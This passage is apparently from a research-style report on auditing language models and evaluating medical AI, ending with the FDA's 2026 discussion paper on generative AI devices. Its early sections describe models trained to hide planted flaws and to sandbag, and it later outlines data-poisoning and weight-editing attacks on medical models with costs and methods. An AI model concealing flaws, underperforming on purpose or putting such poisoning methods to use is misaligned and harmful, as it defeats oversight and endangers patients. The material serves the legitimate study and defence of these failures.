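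Tools that used the models' internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker kind of concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger kind. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted effort on them.

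In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the auditor find a flaw that chat alone usually missed. The model was biased against AI regulation, but only showed this when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor found the bias in one audit out of 16. When it could also see active features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and found the bias in eight. But it found the bias in 15 audits with prefilling and in 15 with text completion, both using prompts from the helper model.

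This is good evidence that a thorough prompt test can beat current tools for examining internals, but part of the advantage may come from how the researchers planted the flaws. Half of the models had learned their flaw from 40,000 documents describing it, and such a model may reproduce one of these documents when it is given raw text to continue. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits on these models. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. A medical model that picked up a bias from old patient records would probably not have seen any document describing that bias.

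The auditor also made poor use of some evidence. In one model, which wrote expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with evidence from prompts. Because every model had a flaw, their results can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

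A deployer may not be able to use the best of these prompt-based tools. Text completion and prefilling require control over the exact text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat product doesn't give.

### When a model explains its own decisions

An auditor can also ask a model why it made a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor when the model's explanation is true, false or missing. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models had learned to state their real rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no explanation. The auditor, again a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others.

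Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any tool can contribute. Suppose the auditor has the observed decisions $D$ and an explanation $V$, and wants to predict the decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. Adding a tool's output $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If $I$ is 0.02 in natural units, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the decisions and the explanation already determine the answer, $I$ is zero and the tool adds nothing.

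The table shows the percentage of decisions that the auditor predicted correctly. Chance is about 50%.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (internals) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder (internals) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

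Asking the model for explanations worked better than any tool that used internals when the explanations were true, but slightly worse than relying on the decisions alone when they were false. When the explanations were false, relevance patching worked best. It refines the gradient method, which here scores each fact by its influence on the balance between "yes" and "no". Sparse autoencoders and several other ways of reading activations did not reliably help.

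To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool's scores separated the facts in the rule from other facts. The gradient methods did this fairly well, while sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. Most of the other tools' scores mainly reflected which facts were in the case, whether or not the decision depended on them. If a tool shows a bank only that the model registered disability benefits, the bank still can't tell whether they affected a loan assessment.

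A baseline in Zhong and colleagues' experiment weakens the case for requiring auditors to examine a model's internals. A simple program searched for rules that fitted the same ten decisions and took a majority vote. It predicted 77.1% of decisions correctly for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, close to the results with relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage because it was given the form of the rules. But the auditors were also unusually handicapped by seeing so few decisions. With only three decisions, relevance patching raised the language-model auditor's accuracy on these models by about 10 points compared with having no tool, and the gain shrank as the number of decisions grew. A bank can run thousands of test applications, which supports mathbabe's argument that auditors can judge a system by its outputs. The argument is weaker for a model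 that reads letters and bank statements, because it could follow far more rules than those that combine ten labelled facts.

### Biased medical models

The experiment most relevant to hospitals is in *How to train your model organism*. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Another language model then audited 163 of these versions. It was told that each one answered medical questions and might be biased, and was given ten of its answers to start with. A separate language model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5.

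Prompts alone worked well for some biases and badly for others. The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Its success closely followed how often the models mentioned each bias in their chain of thought. When the models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% of the time and age only 9% of the time. A hospital that relied on this reasoning would therefore rarely have seen any sign of the age bias.

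Access to the model's internals didn't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues gave the auditor three tools: steering towards honesty, a sparse autoencoder with labels based on hospital notes, and a Jacobian lens, which lists the words the activations are pushing the model towards. All three helped with the racial bias, which was already the easiest flaw to find. In one audit, the lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" beside "dosage" and "minimal". The auditor concluded that the model was underdosing, whereas with prompts alone it had reported only generally unsafe answers. The auditor's grade rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

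With the age bias, steering lowered the average grade by 0.21. In the worst example, a patient in one of the questions was taking valproic acid, and the steered model wrongly mentioned lithium. The auditor suspected that the model linked bipolar disorder with lithium and spent one whole audit on that idea. It never tested the patient's age, and its grade fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

Anyone who suspected this bias could have exposed it with a simple prompt test, by giving the model the same case twice and changing only the patient's age. Wang and colleagues themselves confirmed the bias by comparing cases with and without the relevant feature, and one of their models chose the biased answer in 72% of the cases that had it. In this experiment and the one on AI regulation, internals were useful when they gave the auditor a suspicion, which prompts could then confirm or rule out. With prompts alone,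 the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 available turns, so a more persistent auditor might have found more without internals.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, which may make the flaw unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others, who compared altered models with their originals on unrelated text. The average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the subject of the extra training. A flaw that arises gradually, from millions of varied examples, may not leave such a clear trace.

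Other features of these experiments make the flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit to the flaw, which nobody would normally do to a medical model that had picked up a bias by accident. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't have to reason about when to underperform. They point out that a model's chain of thought might reveal such reasoning.

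Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how well auditing tools detect it. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. The tools' results still varied widely between versions, which suggests that the tools respond to more than a quirk's strength. The method that made a quirk easiest to detect also often differed from one family of models to another.

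The most realistic method was to mix the quirk into a stage of the developer's original training, and it usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Detection was also harder when a new model had picked up the quirk by learning from an altered model's answers. One of the tools, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly and 16.3% of the time in those that learned from another model. The models had about a billion weights, which makes them far smaller than those hospitals use, and the quirks were harmless. Even so, a tool's success on one planted flaw is weak evidence that it would find a natural one.

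Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model under favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a real audit. This follows only if planting a flaw doesn't make it harder to find, and work by Wang and colleagues suggests that it might. They examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training used to plant the rules had made the models worse at ordinary conversation and their written reasoning easy to tell from that of the original model. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with a gentler method. One tool, the logit lens, which estimates a model's likely next words from partway through its calculation, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its poor performance may therefore be due to damage that a model in commercial use wouldn't have.

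But less damage didn't always make flaws easier to find. Among the medical models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in their activations. Among those with the bias about women, those better at conversation showed fewer. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the damage caused the differences. With such mixed results, auditors have no simple way to predict a tool's score on natural flaws from its score on planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on flaws planted in several ways and in several models, which would at least show whether its success depends on one method of training.

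In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the tools generally worked best when the auditor could compare the altered model with the original. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own notes has both versions, so it could look for changes that the fine-tuning introduced. But if the bias was already in the downloaded model, it would be in both versions, and the comparison could easily miss it.

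## Medical models that score well on tests and do badly in use

Developers often support claims about a medical model by citing its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, often in the style of licensing exams. A model can score well and still be unsafe because the questions may not cover the subjects it gets wrong, it may guess answers from clues that a real case wouldn't contain, or people may not manage to use its advice. Researchers have studied each of these problems, and each calls for a different check.

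### False claims in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how false medical claims in training text affect a model. They used The Pile, a collection of text that developers commonly use for training. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 medical topics, which appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing misinformation. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in copies of The Pile with it and trained models on those copies. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted.

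Much smaller amounts of misinformation still did damage. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. Yet the corrupted models performed about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried.

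The experiment doesn't show that any model in use is corrupted. NYU Langone, the medical centre where one of the researchers works, lists GPT-4 and Llama 2 among the models attacked. But TechSpot quotes the researchers as estimating that an attack on the largest Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. An attacker would also have to get the articles into the training data, for example by hiding them in the code of web pages that developers collect. However, false claims can get in without an attacker, because the web already contains many and even medical databases include outdated treatments.

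Better prompts could have caught this fault, since the researchers measured the harm by prompting the models. The benchmarks presumably missed it because few of their questions invited the false claims. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 10% of difficult questions about vaccines and a corrupted one to 14.8%, a tester would need to put about 740 such questions to each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Covering 60 topics this way would take about 44,000 questions per model. A hospital also has no clean copy to compare with, so its clinicians would have to grade the answers against medical references.

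An auditor with the development records could search the training data instead. The 2,000 articles averaged 500 tokens each and made up one in every 100,000 passages of that length. An auditor reading passages at random would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Searching by topic is much faster. The 60 topics average roughly 230,000 mentions each, and if each mention were a separate article, the 2,000 false ones would be nearly 1% of the articles on their topic. The auditor would probably find one within 350 articles, but would have to pick the right topic and recognise the article as false.

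Examining the model's internals looks less promising here. An auditor who doesn't know which subject is affected can't train a probe for it, and the hospital has no clean model to compare the activations with.

Examining a model's internals is more useful if someone tampers with the model after training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks. Searching the training data would not reveal the change, but anyone with both the original and altered weights could compare them and immediately see that they differ.

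Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers with a program that picks out the medical terms and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program flags claims that the database doesn't support. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, so a hospital that rents its model could use it. However, it would probably fail to flag a summary that leaves out an allergy, because it checks only the claims that the summary contains.

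False alarms could also be a serious problem. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the program's precision was 81.3%, meaning that this share of the content it flagged was actually harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful content is. If half of the test content was harmful, the program must also have flagged about 21% of the harmless content. At that rate, in a hospital where only 1% of passages are harmful, about 4% of its alarms would be real.

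### Correct answers without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tests whether models that do well on questions about medical images need the images to answer them. It uses multiple-choice cases from two benchmarks named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. Each case pairs a short patient history with at least one image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. Some of the tests use a subset of 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Random guessing would score 20% on these.

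The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each change for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Change | Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 1,141 from JAMA | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 |
| Image removed | 743 from NEJM | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 |
| Image removed | 175 that require it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| Options reordered, no image | the same 175 | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 |
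| Wrong options replaced with unrelated ones, no image | the same 175 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 |
| Wrong options replaced with unrelated ones, with image | the same 175 | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 from NEJM | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 |

GPT-5's score on the JAMA questions fell by less than four points without the images, so a high score there is poor evidence that it can read an X-ray. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks also judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text.

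On the 175 questions that require an image, GPT-5 got 66 right without one, while guessing would have got about 35. Its score fell to chance when the wrong options were replaced with unrelated ones, which suggests that the original options contained clues. The wrong options may have resembled the right one in a way that revealed it, or the options may have helped the model recognise questions from its training data, since many of these questions are online.

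The evidence from reordering the options is weaker. GPT-5 answered only ten fewer questions correctly without images, and eight more with images, which Gu and colleagues think may be random variation.

Swapping the image produced the largest drops in the table, more than 30 points for both models. Each new image made a previously wrong option correct, and GPT-5 chose that option only about half the time. This is well above chance, so the model was using the image in many cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

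Gu and colleagues instructed the models in every prompt to answer only with one of the options. A medical student given the same instruction would guess too, so the results don't show that GPT-5 would invent a reading if a clinician forgot to attach a scan. GPT-4o, an older model, often refused to answer when the image was missing, and scored 3.4% on the 175 questions. Refusing would be safer in a hospital, but it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

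GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five multiple-choice benchmarks for which Gu and colleagues list scores, but it wrote slightly worse chest X-ray reports by all five of their measures. MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, did much better than both. A radiology department that chose a model by its benchmark scores could therefore pick one that writes worse reports.

More recent models also score well without images. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 along with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Its "mirage-score" is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. By this measure, GPT-5 would score 84% on the NEJM questions above and 96% on the JAMA ones. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On the 175 questions that require an image, GPT-5 would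 score 57%, but random guessing would account for 30 points of that. All four models in *MIRAGE* date from 2025, so the results may not hold for their successors.

Changes to the text of a case can also make a model do worse. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) rewrote cases for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. When the rewritten cases contained contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five of 40 cases where the other three models stayed right. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on another measure by 39%. But all four models recognised urgent cases equally well in the stress tests.

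Better prompts are enough to expose this kind of shortcut, since all of these tests worked by changing inputs. A hospital could do the same without access to the model's weights by sending the same question with the right scan, with no scan and with another patient's scan. It would learn more from free-text answers than from multiple-choice ones.

Access to the model's internals might help check individual answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) investigates whether a model's activations show that it would have given a similar answer without the image. A working probe could flag such answers as the model produces them. But the researchers had to train the probe on labels from a prompt test that compared the model's responses with and without the image. Those labels are imperfect, because a model might read a scan correctly and still give the same answer it would have guessed without the scan.

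Development records could show whether the exam questions were in the training data. They would be less useful for finding clues in the answer options, which a model can use even on questions that were not in its training data.

### Good advice that people couldn't use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario suggested. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions behind their choice. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

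Given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than these participants at identifying conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success, and about as well at choosing a response.

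The models did worse partly because users left out information. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations with participants, compared with 91–99% of the time when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were right, which is little better than picking suggestions at random.

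The models themselves made some of the mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. A prompt test that varied the wording could have found this. Prompt tests had already shown that the models chose the wrong response almost half the time, even when given the full scenario.

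Testing with prompts didn't predict how badly people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success on a scenario was only weakly related to real people's success in choosing a response, and unrelated to real people's success in naming conditions.

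Examining the models' internals wouldn't have closed this gap. A probe might have confirmed that a model could recognise gallstones from a full description, but the prompt tests had already shown that. It couldn't have revealed a symptom the user never typed, or predicted which of two suggestions the user would believe. A developer might use a probe to detect when the model lacks information and make it ask a question, but only a trial, not the probe or the training data, could show whether people answer usefully.

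The study ran between August and October 2024 and used models that were current then. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but say it's unclear whether people using them would do better too. Participants only imagined being ill, and the scenarios covered common conditions. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or be too frightened to describe them well.

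Studies from 2026 examine parts of the problem in newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The groups were small, but the result fits the difficulty participants had choosing among suggestions.

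*SymptomAI* (2026) tests whether a model's diagnoses are more accurate when it is instructed to ask follow-up questions, which could supply the missing information. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker. The trial is much larger than Bean and colleagues', but it scores the model's list of possible diagnoses, whereas theirs scored what people concluded from the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares three sets of instructions for a model that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Every participant uses the model, so the study can show which instructions work best but not whether people would prepare just as well without it.

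Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people who reported medical training answered a licensing-exam question, read an analysis by a model such as GPT-5.1, and explained any change of mind. A hospital could repeat this with its own cases and count how often clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the analysis.

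### Which check catches which failure

The table sets the four checks against the failures in these studies, with tampered weights as a separate case.

| Failure | Better prompts | Model's internals | Development records | Trial with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in the training data | Yes, with enough questions on the right subject | Unlikely without a clean model to compare | Yes, if someone searches the right subject and recognises the falsehood | Only if the subject comes up often |
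| False facts added to finished weights | Yes, with enough questions on the right subject | Yes, by comparison with the original weights | Not from the training data | Only if the subject comes up often |
| Answers that don't depend on the image | Yes, by removing or swapping the image | Perhaps, with a probe | Partly, by finding exam questions in the data | Perhaps, if users rely on the image readings |
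| People can't use the advice | No, even with simulated patients | No | No | Yes |

A trial with users finds common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each model. Even if none had been harmful, by the rule of three the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.5%. None of their ten scenarios was about vaccines, so a model trained on Alber and colleagues' poisoned data could have completed the trial without repeating the false claims in that data.

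User trials are also slower than prompt tests. Collecting the responses took nearly eight weeks, and a developer might change the model in that time. A hospital could rerun its prompt tests on the new version in a day and save user trials for changes that affect how people interact with the product, such as a new way of asking about symptoms.

Cost is less of an obstacle, at least for a study with volunteers and invented cases. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would add much more. Trials with real patients cost far more and need safeguards against bad advice.

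Developers can often sell medical AI without such a trial. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr et al., 2026) describes an analysis of roughly 1,000 AI devices that the FDA, the US medical regulator, had cleared for sale. Most of the devices that public companies later recalled had never gone through clinical testing, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The analysis covers AI devices in general, so it doesn't show how often language models fail because they skipped a trial.

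## The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI in medical devices

On 18 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers devices that use language models or other models that generate text, images or sound. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions, which the public had until 19 October to answer. It is not guidance or draft guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change in policy, sets no expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit existing processes, while those about monitoring afterwards may need new powers. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the approach as a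 whole would almost certainly need a change in the law.

The FDA's discussion paper applies only to software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that software doesn't become a device just because it includes AI. Innolitics, a firm that prepares companies' submissions to the FDA, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that tools for clinical documentation may fall outside the definition, which could exclude an assistant that only summarises charts. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises the FDA for not saying which functions count as devices. If a hospital's assistant isn't a device, the FDA won't review it, and the hospital has to rely on its own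 tests and the developer's.

### Why the FDA compares devices with clinicians

Testers usually check medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". This concern fits the calculation that supporting a claim of one error in a million takes 3 million tests without an error.

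The FDA calls its alternative a competency-based approach. A medical school examines a student's knowledge and reasoning, has her practise under supervision, and expects her to apply what she has learned to combinations of symptoms she was never shown. A device would similarly take a set of standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The company would then check it under real or realistic conditions, in a step called clinical confirmation. Further checks would follow once it was on sale.

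The company would test the finished product it intends to sell, not the foundation model alone. This avoids the "abstraction error" that Brundage and colleagues describe.

### The risk grid

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

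- The function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- It directs someone towards an action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other scale measures, from limited to severe, the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output. A function rated higher on either scale would generally need more evidence.

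Innolitics reports some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advising someone whether to go to hospital for chest pain, or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, is high risk, even though the device only provides information. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

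Lenz compares the grid to the usual method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Roughly, the expected harm from one use is

$$p \times u \times s,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $u$ is the probability that nobody catches the error in time, and $s$ is the severity of the harm. The scale for independence stands in for $u$, because people have fewer chances to catch the mistakes of a device that acts alone. The other scale is $s$. The tests have to supply $p$.

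However, independence is an imperfect guide to $u$. A chart summary doesn't direct anyone's actions, but a clinician who reads only the summary can't notice that an allergy is missing from it. The FDA recognises a similar problem with measurements and laboratory tests, whose results users often can't check, and is considering a higher risk rating for them. The same reasoning would justify a higher rating for any summary that people read instead of the chart.

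The FDA would judge what a device does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation wouldn't lower its rating. The agency would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chatbot may start with general information and end by telling someone what to do. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily would count as a harm, as would failing to send people who need to go.

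Devices for patients might get a higher rating than devices for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers, objects to presuming this. It argues that a tool that collects points to discuss at a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is fair, but Bean and colleagues' participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, which supports the FDA's concern about tools that patients act on directly.

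The grid is still too vague for companies to use. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes in existing device law. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could rate similar products differently. It also fears that a small difference in rating could greatly change the requirements, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of reducing risk.

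### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA lists ten abilities that benchmarking could cover, and a company would test the ones relevant to its device. The table is based on Innolitics' account.

| Group | Ability | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Delay, false reassurance, sending too few or too many people for urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Giving in to manipulative prompts, drifting off in long conversations, refusing legitimate requests |
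| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors about current guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, overlooked diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function, wrong units, implausible values |
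| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that patients can't follow, pressure, encouraging too much trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Different answers when testers repeat or reword a question or reorder its details |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some populations, dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
| Agents | Planning and acting | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

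This is much broader than a licensing exam and covers several failures that exam scores missed. But all ten abilities would be tested with prompts, a method that is poor at detecting rare errors.

The FDA would require companies to set their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the foundation model. Innolitics, which has been asking the FDA to accept language models as graders since 2024, suggests that people could mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and use them to train a model to grade the rest. This would make large tests affordable, but checking the model against a few hundred reports marked by people would reveal only its more frequent mistakes.

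According to Innolitics, the FDA also recognises three weaknesses of public benchmarks: the questions may have been in a model's training data, scores may already be near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data. These organisations could keep the questions secret, and reviewers could compare different products on the same test.

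It's less clear what a pass should mean. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". But a device can match clinicians' error rate and still spread the risk differently. Suppose doctors miss one allergy in 1,000, and each doctor misses different ones. A model could match this rate while making all its mistakes on notes in one clinic's old template. That clinic's patients would then bear all the risk, and the same fault would affect every hospital that uses the product.

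The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It would rather have devices tested on how well they do specific tasks, with reports of where they are unreliable. The FDA already plans to choose tests based on a device's intended use, so the two positions may differ more in wording than in practice. Lenz thinks the new terms essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz also sees a gap earlier in the process, because companies should derive their pass marks from design requirements, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

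### Five ways to confirm the results

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not show how a device will perform with real users. Innolitics lists five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on past patients' data.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device processes current cases, but clinicians don't see its outputs and care doesn't change.
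3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, in some designs without knowing whether a person or the device produced it.
5. In a prospective study, the company follows what happens when people use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. For a tool that drafts reports, a shadow deployment could be informative, since clinicians can compare its drafts with the reports they wrote without it. A shadow deployment also tests the tool on the hospital's own notes, including unusual ones that a benchmark might lack.

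Shadow deployment is much weaker evidence for a device that gives advice, because nobody acts on the output. It would have missed the main problem in Bean and colleagues' study, which was how people described their symptoms and interpreted the answers. Old records would have missed this too, because they don't contain patients' replies to the device's follow-up questions. Actors can reply, but they know which symptoms in their script matter, whereas a real patient may not mention them. A company that sells medical advice to the public would therefore need a study with untrained users, even if other products didn't. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

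The FDA also asks how companies should choose sample sizes, and concedes that some of these studies may be too small for the usual statistical tests of effectiveness. By the rule of three, even if a study found no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitored the device more closely afterwards. According to Crowell & Moring, the company could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and look for drift, a gradual change in performance as the patients, the data or the model change.

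These would catch different problems. Repeating the benchmarks can reveal that an update has damaged the model, but not that a hospital has started to send it a new kind of note. Clinicians who review real outputs might notice the new notes, but slowly. Suppose a hospital produces 5,000 summaries a day, one in 1,000 has a dangerous omission, and clinicians check 200 a week. On average, they will find one faulty summary every five weeks, and the hospital will produce about 175 faulty summaries in that time.

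Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study done months before launch measures one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring after launch continues and can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that paying for early studies can bankrupt a company before it has any sales. Innolitics sells services to these companies, but its point about versions is sound, because a trial of an older model is poor evidence about a newer one.

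The argument's weakness is that monitoring finds failures after they have reached patients. That may be acceptable for a device that suggests hydrocortisone, but much less so for one that starts stroke treatment. The trade also depends on companies doing the monitoring. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed companies to settle some questions about effectiveness with data gathered after sale, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. In an earlier consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed new universal monitoring requirements as duplicative, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. If companies won the lighter review and then resisted the monitoring, patients would have less protection than they do now.

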